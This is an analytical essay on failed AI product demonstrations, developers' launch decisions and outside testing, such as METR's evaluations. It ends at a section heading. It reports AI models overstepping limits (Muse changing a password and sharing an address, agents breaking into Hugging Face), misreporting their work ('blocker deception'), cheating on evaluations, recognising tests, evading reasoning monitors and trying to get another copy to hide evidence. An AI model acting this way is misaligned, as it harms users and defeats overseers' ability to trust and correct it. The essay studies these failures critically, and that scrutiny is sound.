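In the second failure at Connect, Zuckerberg tried four times to answer a video call on new glasses with a built-in display. He could hear the call but couldn't accept it. Bosworth traced this to a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which two processes run. The display had gone to sleep just as the first call arrived, and when Zuckerberg woke it, the software didn't show the option to answer. The same fault blocked the later calls, so the four failed attempts were not independent.

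Bosworth said that Meta had tested video calls "a hundred times" without seeing this bug. Even if those tests were independent and none of them failed, they could rule out only failure rates above about 3%. A timing bug can be much rarer. If it appeared only when a call arrived within one particular twentieth of a second in each minute, a hundred calls at random moments would miss it about 92% of the time.

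Testers could improve their chances of finding the fault by sending calls just before the display goes to sleep, as it does so, and just after, and by repeating this with small changes in timing. But they would first have to suspect that the two events might interfere with each other. A limited preview is a better way to find faults that nobody suspects.

Neither of Bosworth's explanations involves the Wi-Fi. When Fortune (2025) covered the show the next day, the Wi-Fi excuses were the only explanations available. A presenter who has just seen a system fail is guessing at the cause, so a diagnosis from the stage deserves little weight. Later diagnoses usually come from the developer too, which has a reason to blame the venue rather than its product.

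### A robot that fell at Computex

At the 2026 Computex trade show in Taipei, a humanoid robot with a Qualcomm chip walked on stage to help present a keynote about itself, then collapsed. Staff covered it with a sheet. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express (2026), Qualcomm attributed the fall to a "brief communication glitch" that caused a fault and started a controlled shutdown. The company said the robot had lowered itself to its knees in a "safe-collapse" sequence and that the safety systems had worked as intended.

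NDTV (2026) describes a robot falling face-first and noisily. How it fell matters because a safe collapse protects people only if the robot goes down where and how its designers planned. Qualcomm didn't say in its statement which parts had lost contact with each other, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault was in a radio link, a cable or the software. Nothing in the statement suggests that an AI model made a bad decision.

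Shutting down may still have been right, because a robot that has lost contact with its controller could hurt someone if it keeps walking. Its designers have to choose how long an interruption it should tolerate. A longer limit means fewer falls but more time in which a heavy machine moves without proper control. During rehearsals, the team could have cut the connection on purpose at different points in the robot's stride and recorded where it landed. The Princeton researchers did something similar when they interrupted an agent's tools in their tests.

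NDTV also reports that a Russian robot fell on its face on stage in November 2025 and that the head of the company blamed calibration. Cutting the connection would not reveal a calibration fault. To find one, the team would have to set the robot up on the actual stage and let it walk there.

### An answer that nobody checked

Google's February 2023 advertisement for its Bard chatbot is a clearer case of a model making a factual error. The short animation, posted on Twitter, showed a user asking which James Webb Space Telescope discoveries they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had actually done that in 2004, according to the South China Morning Post's *Google's ChatGPT rival Bard gives wrong answer in ad, sending shares diving*.

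9to5Google (2023) noted that the wrong answer was in the only specific example of Bard's output that Google shared when it announced the product. Google said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing and pointed to a programme for outside testers it was starting that week. Such a programme can help estimate how often a chatbot gets facts wrong, but this advertisement needed a much smaller check. Users quickly pointed out that Google could have found the mistake with its own search engine, according to OPB's *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (2023).

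Even if Bard had been accurate on average, its answer would still have needed checking, because an answer with three points is more likely to contain a mistake than any one of those points. Some Google employees had doubts about Bard before its launch, but even a team that fully trusts its model should read an answer before publishing it.

Shares in Google's parent company fell by nearly 8% on the day Reuters reported the mistake about a telescope, according to Fortune (2023). Google also held an event about Bard in Paris that day, so it isn't certain that the mistake alone caused the fall.

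### A conversation made from still pictures

Google's December 2023 film "Hands-on with Gemini" looks like a live conversation in which a person talks, draws and moves objects while the Gemini model answers aloud. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google confirmed that it had prompted the model with text and still frames from the footage. The company had explained much of this in a blog post, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), on the day the film came out.

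| Scene | What viewers seem to see | What the model received |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | The model works out what the duck is made of after the person squeezes it | A still picture, and a written statement that the duck squeaks |
| Cups and ball | The model follows a ball under moving cups | The ball's starting position, two worked examples, and still pictures of a further swap |
| World map | The model invents a guessing game when the person asks for an idea | The rules of the game, with one wrong and one right guess as examples |

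The BBC concludes from the last case that the model hadn't invented the game. This is probably right, though Chen's post covers only "some of" the prompts behind the film, so the team may also have tried the open request that viewers hear.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a Fortune (2023) conference that the video was "completely real", because all the prompts and responses were real. That may be true of the model's words, but critics objected mainly to the inputs. The video is good evidence that Gemini could reason about pictures when given written hints, but no evidence that it could follow live speech and video.

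The film also doesn't show how often the model succeeded. Chen admits that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" with the cups, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it. Neither the post nor the film's captions give the number of attempts, so viewers can learn very little about reliability from a selected success.

Google disclosed some of the editing. The law firm Kelley Drye notes that the film opened with a caption about shortened sequences. Viewers had to click to see a longer note below the film, where Google linked to the blog post and added that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. But someone could read both notes and still believe that the model was watching a video. Google could have caught this by showing the film to a few outsiders and asking them how the model received its information. It could also have asked an employee to repeat each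 scene by speaking to the product and holding objects up to a camera.

### Films of products that customers couldn't use

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a car driving itself through streets and along a highway. The opening text said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Chief executive Elon Musk promoted the video with the words "Tesla drives itself".

In a July 2022 deposition, Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, described how the company had made the film. The car followed a predetermined route from Menlo Park to Palo Alto that the team had mapped in 3D. Drivers had to take over during test runs, and a car crashed into a fence while trying to park itself, according to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report. Elluswamy said the film did not show what Autopilot could do in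 a production car at the time.

He also said that the film was supposed to portray "what was possible to build into the system". Many companies show prototypes, which is fine as long as viewers know they are seeing a future product. But Tesla never mentioned the mistakes in the film or in its public comments, Fortune (2023) reports. A caption could have stated the route, the number of attempts and how often a driver took over. The team already had the damaging information, so the failure was more in disclosure than in testing.

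The testimony came from a lawsuit over a 2018 crash that killed Walter Huang, who was using Autopilot. US investigators had concluded that his distraction and the system's limitations probably caused the crash, and that Tesla's poor monitoring of drivers contributed. The case illustrates why it matters whether drivers know what such a system can't do, although the findings don't show that Huang had relied on the film.

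Apple also showed features long before customers could use them. In June 2024, it previewed a Siri assistant that could draw on the user's own messages and emails. In one example, a user asked about their mother's flight and lunch plans. Apple then advertised these features with the iPhone 16, but delayed them in March 2025, according to MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026). Apple announced the revamped assistant in June 2026 and planned to release it that September.

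Apple's case differs from a failed demonstration because the features were missing from the product. Someone outside the marketing team could have checked by typing the advertised request into the software buyers would receive. If it didn't work, the advertisement needed to state prominently that the feature didn't exist yet and give an honest estimate of when it would.

### Robots with hidden operators

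Tesla's Optimus robots mixed with guests at a company event near Los Angeles in October 2024. Employees remotely oversaw many of those interactions and controlled some of the robots' abilities, according to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). BNN Bloomberg's version of the same report, *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024), adds that the robots used AI to walk without outside control.

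A guest who watched a robot chat could therefore learn something about its walking and its hands, but not whether software could hold the conversation. Tesla didn't advertise the operators. At least one robot told guests, "Today, I'm assisted by a human", according to Fortune (2025), but guests who didn't meet that robot had no such warning. An inexpensive sign beside each robot, listing what a person controlled and what the software did, would have solved the problem.

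A heavy robot can hurt someone if it falls in a crowd, which is a good reason to have an operator watching who can step in. Teams can still disclose that they use an operator and report how often the operator intervened. If a robot serves a hundred drinks and the operator takes over for thirty of them, the audience has seen at most seventy successes by the software.

After a company has used hidden operators in one demonstration, people are likely to suspect them in later ones. In December 2025, an Optimus robot in Miami knocked over the water bottles it was handing out, raised its hands towards its face and fell backwards. Some viewers thought the gesture looked like an operator taking off a headset. This is speculation, and Tesla hadn't commented when BGR published *Tesla Optimus Robot's Public Failure Has To Be Seen To Be Believed*. Tesla could settle the question by publishing logs of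 the control signals.

### Legal consequences

US authorities can act against a company for claiming more than it has tested. DoNotPay sold a subscription service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that the company had never tested whether the service matched a human lawyer at producing documents and giving advice, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The final order, which the FTC (2025) approved 5–0, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from claiming that the service performs like a real lawyer without sufficient evidence.

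DoNotPay settled the FTC's allegations without admitting or denying them, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The order concerns advertising claims, not a particular demonstration, but a demonstration can make the same kind of claim. A company that shows its chatbot writing one good contract and says the chatbot can replace a lawyer would still have to compare it with lawyers on many documents to support that claim, preferably with graders who don't know who wrote each one.

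The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the US advertising industry's system of self-regulation, opened an inquiry into whether the Gemini film accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how quickly. Google agreed to unlist the film, so that it no longer comes up in searches, and to show it only alongside the blog post. NAD then closed the case without reviewing the claims on their merits, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024), so there is no ruling that the film was deceptive. Kelley Drye reports that NAD wasn't worried about viewers who saw the film together with the explanation. The firm infers from the outcome that companies must at least disclose any important edits clearly.

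In 2025, NAD recommended that Apple change or drop its claims about the availability of certain AI features, according to Information Age's *Apple to pay iPhone users over delayed Siri AI*. Buyers also sued Apple for false advertising, arguing in their complaint that they had bought phones for features that "did not exist or were materially misrepresented". Apple agreed to settle for $250 million, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026). It denied wrongdoing, and no court found that it had broken the law.

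Eligible buyers can claim $25 per device, which may rise to $95 if few people claim. At $25 each, the $250 million fund can cover only about 10 million of the roughly 37 million eligible devices, before any costs. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in July 2026. The claims website was live by 21 September, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026), and *Apple Intelligence Settlement* (Levine, 2026) gives 21 December as the deadline. Neither of these September reports mentions final approval, which the settlement also needs.

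Shareholders can also sue over a presentation. In June 2025, the investor Eric Tucker filed a proposed class action alleging that Apple had made false statements about the new Siri and that these had hurt its share price. MacTech's *Apple’s class action lawsuit over the delayed ‘more personalized’ Siri* (2026) describes the complaint but gives no outcome.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

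Nobody keeps a list of all AI demonstrations, and journalists have little reason to write about one that goes as planned. These cases therefore don't establish that live demonstrations usually fail, or that one company's systems are worse than another's. Suppose two companies' systems each fail in 2% of live demonstrations. One company gives five demonstrations a year and has a 10% chance of at least one failure. The other gives 200 and has a 98% chance, so it will probably look less competent in the news.

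Even for a single event, accounts can differ on how many demonstrations failed. The Dutch site Dutchcowboys' *OpenAI komt met 'lieve AI-agent' Dot* says that several went completely wrong, while Landymore and The American Bazaar describe only one failure. Engadget's live blog, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), mentions other demonstrations on the day Dots went silent, including one in which a coding agent was given an app to rewrite in another programming language. Calculating a failure rate would require counting every attempt and deciding beforehand whether a ten-second silence is a failure.

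A live format can be more honest even when the demonstration visibly fails. Apple's presentation went smoothly, but customers waited two years for the features. Meta's live demonstrations failed, although UploadVR's writer had used Live AI successfully and several news outlets had made video calls with the new glasses. Bosworth defended live shows by saying that audiences understand that a hall with thousands of active radios isn't like ordinary use, and that people can read reviews or try the product themselves.

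His defence is stronger for the video call than for the cooking demonstration, where the glasses used a special server that customers would never use. Even a success there would have been weaker evidence about the product than it seemed. A live demonstration is more informative when the presenter uses the same software and servers as customers and discloses any differences.

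## Developers' own decisions to launch or hold back

A developer that releases a flawed system either didn't know about the flaw or knew and went ahead. More testing can help a developer that didn't know, but if managers overruled staff who reported the problem, it won't help unless the results can stop a launch. OpenAI had some of both problems with its GPT-4o update of April 2025 and published an unusually detailed account of what happened.

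### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, its memory of each user, and recent data. The released version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this excessive agreement with the user sycophancy.

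OpenAI traces the problem to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The score is a weighted combination of several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

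Two changes that are harmless separately can together make a model favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for pleasing the user, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change gives pleasing the user 20% of the weight, the honest answer still wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If another change adds a further 20%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A team that tested each change separately would see no problem, so it would have to test the combined model for flattery.

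OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, but none of its evaluations tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work wasn't yet part of its launch process. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The A/B result was weak evidence against sycophancy because flattery could earn thumbs-up ratings, which the training had rewarded and the A/B test counted among its measures.

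Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back on these impressions alone, but launched it because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

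It is easier to see in hindsight that testers' unease should have delayed a launch. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. Their unease then raises the chance that an update is bad from 10% to 25%. If users like a bad but flattering update as much as a good one, a favourable A/B test doesn't lower that figure. At 25%, a delay is worthwhile if a bad launch would do more than three times as much damage as an unnecessary delay. OpenAI's account doesn't include how many good updates also made its testers uneasy, so outsiders can't work out how strong the warning was.

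Besides launching or cancelling, OpenAI could have found out what the testers had noticed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government officials, points to public sets of test questions for sycophancy. These might not have caught a model that encourages someone's anger. OpenAI lacked the crucial information when it decided, but the testers' unease was a good reason to look further and a hint about where to look.

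OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

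The update still reached a very large number of people. OpenAI estimated at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Georgetown Law cites a case in which a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. If one in 10,000 weekly users is in a similar crisis, that is 50,000 people, but an A/B test with 50,000 users would include only about five. Even if all five got a terrible answer, the average ratings would hardly change.

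### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised several changes to its launch process in May 2025. Outsiders can check some of them against what it did later.

| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Let deception, unreliability or personality problems stop a launch | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly over deception |
| Test for sycophancy before launches | OpenAI said it was adding such tests, but had published no technical details by July 2025 |
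| Let volunteers try some models early | OpenAI ran limited previews in 2026, but with partners or testers it had selected |
| Give more weight to hands-on testers | Hard to check from outside |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | OpenAI developed deployment simulation; the A/B tests are hard to check |
| Announce updates together with their known limitations | OpenAI reported several regressions when it released GPT-6.2 in November 2026 |

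Georgetown Law reviewed the promises in July 2025 and found only high-level summaries of OpenAI's fixes and no independent verification. The evidence has since improved, but it is better for large launches than for small updates like the one that went wrong. The previews also had a different purpose from the promised volunteer phase. GPT-5.6 went first to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Such partners may be good at finding security problems, but they are unlikely to ask the model for personal advice, such as whether to end a marriage.

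Newer tests can also miss similar faults, as OpenAI's deployment simulation did when it underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance.

### Staff warnings and shortened tests

Google employees gave a much more explicit warning about the Bard chatbot in 2023. In April, Bloomberg reported that one had written to colleagues that Bard was worse than useless and had asked the company not to launch it. Bard had given others dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving. According to Bloomberg, the manager responsible for reviewing such risks overruled members of her team who had concluded that Bard wasn't ready. She replied that she had corrected mistaken assumptions in their assessment and added further risks, and that a group of senior leaders had then approved a limited, experimental launch. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

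In this case the information was available, and the dispute was over whether it should prevent a launch that Google labelled an experiment. The label lowers the standard a product has to meet only if users notice it and change how they use the product. A wrong answer about how to surface from a dive could hurt someone just as badly if it came from an experiment.

OpenAI had little time to test the original GPT-4o for safety before its launch in May 2024. The Washington Post reported two months later that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had already chosen. The team had about a week, and staff received invitations to a launch party before they knew the results. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners but recognised that the launch had been stressful. A member of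 the team said the week had been long enough to complete the tests, though the company was rethinking how it did them.

If the launch date is fixed, a bad test result comes when it is hardest to act on. The team can still stop the launch, but someone has to cancel the event and explain the delay. Completing every test therefore doesn't show that the results could have changed the decision.

In the third report, from April 2025, the Financial Times said that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That could be true, and the effect on safety depends on which faults the automated tests can find. Suppose a fault takes an average of 60 days of testing to discover and is equally likely to turn up on any day. Six months of testing will find it about 95% of the time, compared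 with 11% for one week. If automation makes testing ten times as fast, a week finds it 69% of the time. But if the fault appears only when a skilled tester pursues something odd, automating the other tests leaves the figure near 11%.

Georgetown Law lists the shortened testing among several events that preceded the sycophantic update: OpenAI had dissolved a safety team in May 2024, many safety researchers had left, and in early 2025 the company released two products before publishing their safety reports. These events are consistent with OpenAI rushing, but OpenAI didn't cite a lack of time in its own account of the April update, and another month of the same tests wouldn't have measured sycophancy.

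### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal's report. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

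GPT-6.1 Astra reported its own actions less honestly than its predecessor did. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. OpenAI's Saachi Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and avoiding "laziness", or giving up at the first obstacle, which GPT-6.1 Astra did less often.

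The ticket assistant faces the same trade-off if a customer's card fails. A lazy assistant abandons the booking, and an overreaching one charges another card from the customer's account. Suppose a new version gives up on 10% of bookings instead of 20%, but exceeds its authority on 3% instead of 1%. Its success rate rises from 79% to 87%. A launch team that looked only at that rate would prefer the new version, even though it makes unauthorised charges three times as often. The team therefore needs a separate limit on unauthorised actions.

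OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The timing was inconvenient because the company's developer conference, where it had launched models in earlier years, was the next day. In other ways the decision was easier than most. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and another incident would have been especially damaging after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also endorsed a call that month to slow the development of the most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A startup with one product and six months of cash would find it much harder to cancel a launch.

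Still, the case shows that developers don't always launch. OpenAI's staff found a problem and managers acted on it, at some cost to the company. The case doesn't show how often this happens, because outsiders don't hear about most of the candidates a developer rejects. OpenAI also gave no figures for how far this one had regressed.

Although OpenAI cancelled one GPT-6.1 model, it released another in October, GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software. *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Terra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and disclose its limitations. This doesn't show how Terra would have compared with the cancelled model. Terra also reached OpenAI's highest danger level for cybersecurity, but OpenAI released it with the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra.

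### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

After the cancellation, OpenAI planned to find the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the news of the cancellation, along with a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The release came days before its rival Anthropic was due to go public and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to want a new flagship, but this isn't evidence that those reasons changed its decision.

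OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work. It has a section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception". For example, the ticket assistant might report that it had compared all the fares when one railway's website had failed to load.

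In early tests, the models were also worse at resisting attempts to get round their rules. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI fixed this before launch by tightening the limits on what they would help with, but it released them without fixing the omissions, whose causes it said it was investigating. The company accepted that the stricter limits made the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for legitimate security work.

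GPT-6.2's incomplete reports to the user resemble one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may be much milder in GPT-6.2, OpenAI may have accepted it because the model stays within its authority, or the company may have lowered its standard. Outsiders can't tell which without figures for the cancelled model. Comparing each model with its predecessor also lets standards slip gradually. If each release may omit obstacles 10% more often than the last, the rate nearly doubles over seven releases, even though no single increase looks serious. A limit fixed in advance would prevent this.

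The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praises OpenAI for plainly reporting the lower resistance but doubts that similar scores mean similar safety. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its scores are therefore weaker evidence of readiness than the same scores from a less test-aware model.

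### Meta's Muse

Mark Zuckerberg has offered Meta's Muse, an agent that operates apps on a user's behalf, as an example of a product that its developer chose to hold back. A week after Muse's release in September 2026, he wrote that Meta had delayed it for several months to work on safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

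The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* gives a less flattering account, from insiders, of how the delay ended. Meta's head of AI products demonstrated the agent, Muse, to the board of directors in February. By April the company had a version it could have released, but in tests with employees the agent sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. Meta spent months working on these problems. In August an agent from Instinct, a startup with 14 employees, started to become popular. Three people with knowledge of a meeting that month said that Zuckerberg, afraid of falling behind, declared Muse ready despite the risks. Two of them said that the executives in charge knew about problems in recent tests, including one in which Muse changed a user's password without permission.

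Meta released Muse on 8 September. A spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct had led Zuckerberg to push for the release, and pointed to the months of delay as proof that Meta wanted to get it right. Both accounts can be partly true, because Meta could have postponed the launch for good reasons in spring and still ended the delay for bad ones in August. The delay shows that Meta gave safety some weight, but not that Muse had met a standard by the time it came out.

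If the insiders are right, Meta had the information and the chief executive decided to launch despite it. But they don't say whether Meta fixed the password fault and tested again before the launch.

After launch, Muse gave a user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace without permission. It also read another user's private text messages and mentioned what it had learned. The newspaper calls these "hiccups" and reports only a few of them among Muse's 1.8 million daily users. But users may never find out that their agent shared their address, so the number of reported cases is a minimum.

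### Testing the two arguments against the cases

The cases partly support the view that a developer is best placed to judge its own system. In most of them, people inside the company noticed problems before the public did. Google's staff had used Bard, Meta's had tried Muse, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that its automated tests had missed. An outside evaluator with a week to test and no record of earlier versions might have noticed less.

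The argument against leaving this decision to developers is that they have deadlines and rivals, and are used to giving their systems inputs that work. The cases support the first two points better than the third. Deadlines shortened the tests of GPT-4o in 2024, and Muse was released after a rival's success. Familiar inputs may have contributed to the sycophantic update. OpenAI admits that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen a year earlier, and that such use hadn't been a primary focus. Its evaluations were therefore better suited to the uses it already knew well.

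The developer's staff may be the best people to find a fault, but its managers have reasons to discount what the staff find. This favours keeping testing inside the company but giving someone other than the product's managers a say in the launch decision. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of cases suggests, because newspapers can report an ignored warning only if someone gave one and later talked about it. The share of failures that happened because nobody inside noticed the fault is probably higher than in these cases.

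Zuckerberg argues that developers already have an incentive to build models that behave well, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and a company whose model causes harm may have to pay for it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, likewise expects market pressure to hold companies to account. Market pressure works for faults that customers notice and dislike, since an assistant that books the wrong train will lose customers. But the users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic model, so a company that simply followed demand would have kept it. OpenAI withdrew the update once it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as the company had intended, so it was applying a standard other than popularity.

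Liability can also take years to establish in court, whereas a developer benefits immediately from launching before a competitor. Meta released Muse about three weeks before OpenAI announced its own agent, Dots, and one analyst told the newspaper that the most interesting thing about Muse was that Meta launched first.

### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI wrote after the sycophancy episode that its "evals won't catch everything." If some faults appear only in real use, a company should release early to a few people, watch closely, and widen access as it learns.

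A limited preview can reveal a rare mistake while harming few people, provided that someone notices the harm. Suppose the ticket assistant makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 conversations. A preview of 30,000 conversations has a 95% chance of revealing the mistake and will harm about three customers. Open access with a million conversations a day would harm about 100 people on the first day. But if only one harmed customer in twenty reports the mistake, the company needs a preview of 600,000 conversations to have the same chance of hearing about it, and about 60 people will be harmed. Better monitoring therefore makes a preview safer as well as more informative.

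OpenAI had already released the sycophantic update to a small group of real users in an A/B test. The test didn't reveal the problem because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the model. The company then released the update to everyone in about a day. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people only if someone had read the model's responses or asked users about more than whether they liked an answer.

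Developers can also release a model's individual abilities in stages. OpenAI planned to do this with GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity features, extending them from the first testers to more people who defend computer systems. This limits misuse while the company learns how well its safeguards work. The company learns less about how ordinary customers will fare, because the testers are experts who know what they are trying out.

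The main objection to gradual release is that users can be harmed while the developer learns. A volunteer who knows the risks can reasonably accept some of them. The people who received the GPT-4o update hadn't volunteered, and OpenAI hadn't announced it in advance. Georgetown Law asks how the company told them afterwards that the model had given answers designed to please them. For anyone who had followed the model's advice, knowing this was more important than getting the old model back.

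OpenAI can rightly reply that keeping a good model from people harms them too, and that nobody can find every fault in advance. But this doesn't justify exposing users to faults that a simple test would have found. These are also weaker arguments for releasing agents than for releasing chatbots, because an agent's mistakes are harder to undo. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day, but once a stranger has a user's address, withdrawing Muse can't undo that. Some of the people at risk aren't customers. The private messages that Muse read had presumably come from other people, who had never agreed to try it.

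Holding a model back from the public doesn't fully protect outsiders. Many of the known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never planned to release, according to Mint. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one such incident in September, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

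## Outside testing and surveys of what developers disclose

An outside tester has no launch date to meet and no colleagues to disappoint with a bad result. This could help where managers discount what their own staff find. But an outsider knows less about the system and depends on the developer for much of the information about it.

Outside testers have found faults that developers missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that a US government team found in ChatGPT Agent. In 2026 an employee of METR, the organisation behind the programmer experiments, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Employees of METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI with a similar result, according to METR.

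These results show that new testers find new faults. They are weaker evidence that outsiders judge overall readiness better than developers do. To test that, both groups would have to record forecasts for the same launches and compare them with what happened.

### How an outside test works

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, illustrates the access and information a tester has to negotiate for. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided online access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

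Testers need to know whether the safeguards are on, because this affects what a result means. A test with safeguards off might show that the ticket assistant is able to charge a stranger's card, while a test with them on shows whether a customer could get it to do so. Testing with safeguards off can also be dangerous. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests, some of which use lowered safeguards on purpose.

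METR tried to measure the length of software tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got three very different scores depending on how it treated the cheating, and considered none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

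METR found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported incidents inside the company and so would probably notice worse tendencies too. This inference is weaker for misbehaviour that a model tries to hide, and the reported incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour. If a model that hides its misbehaviour is as likely to pass a test as one that behaves well, a pass is no evidence either way. METR thinks that telling the two apart takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-launch tests don't include.

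OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and says their review didn't change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR's account of the arrangement doesn't mention any power to delay the release. A tester without that power can stop a launch only by persuading the developer or warning the public, so a right to publish is much more valuable if it applies before the launch.

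### Reviewing the developer's argument

An outsider can also check a developer's reasoning without repeating its tests. For a review of Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risks, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to questions, and interviewed key employees. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the overall risk level Anthropic assigned to Claude Opus 4.6 but had reservations about several of the supporting claims.

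A later review was less favourable. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the danger from models automating AI research was low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the review seems to have improved the document. But it came about three months after the report's date, too late to inform any launch decision made in between.

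Such a review is limited by the material the reviewers see. The February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used the model, and summarised the results. Reviewers who see only a summary can point out that a survey of staff opinion is weak evidence of faster research, but they can't check the answers for errors.

### Evaluators inside the company

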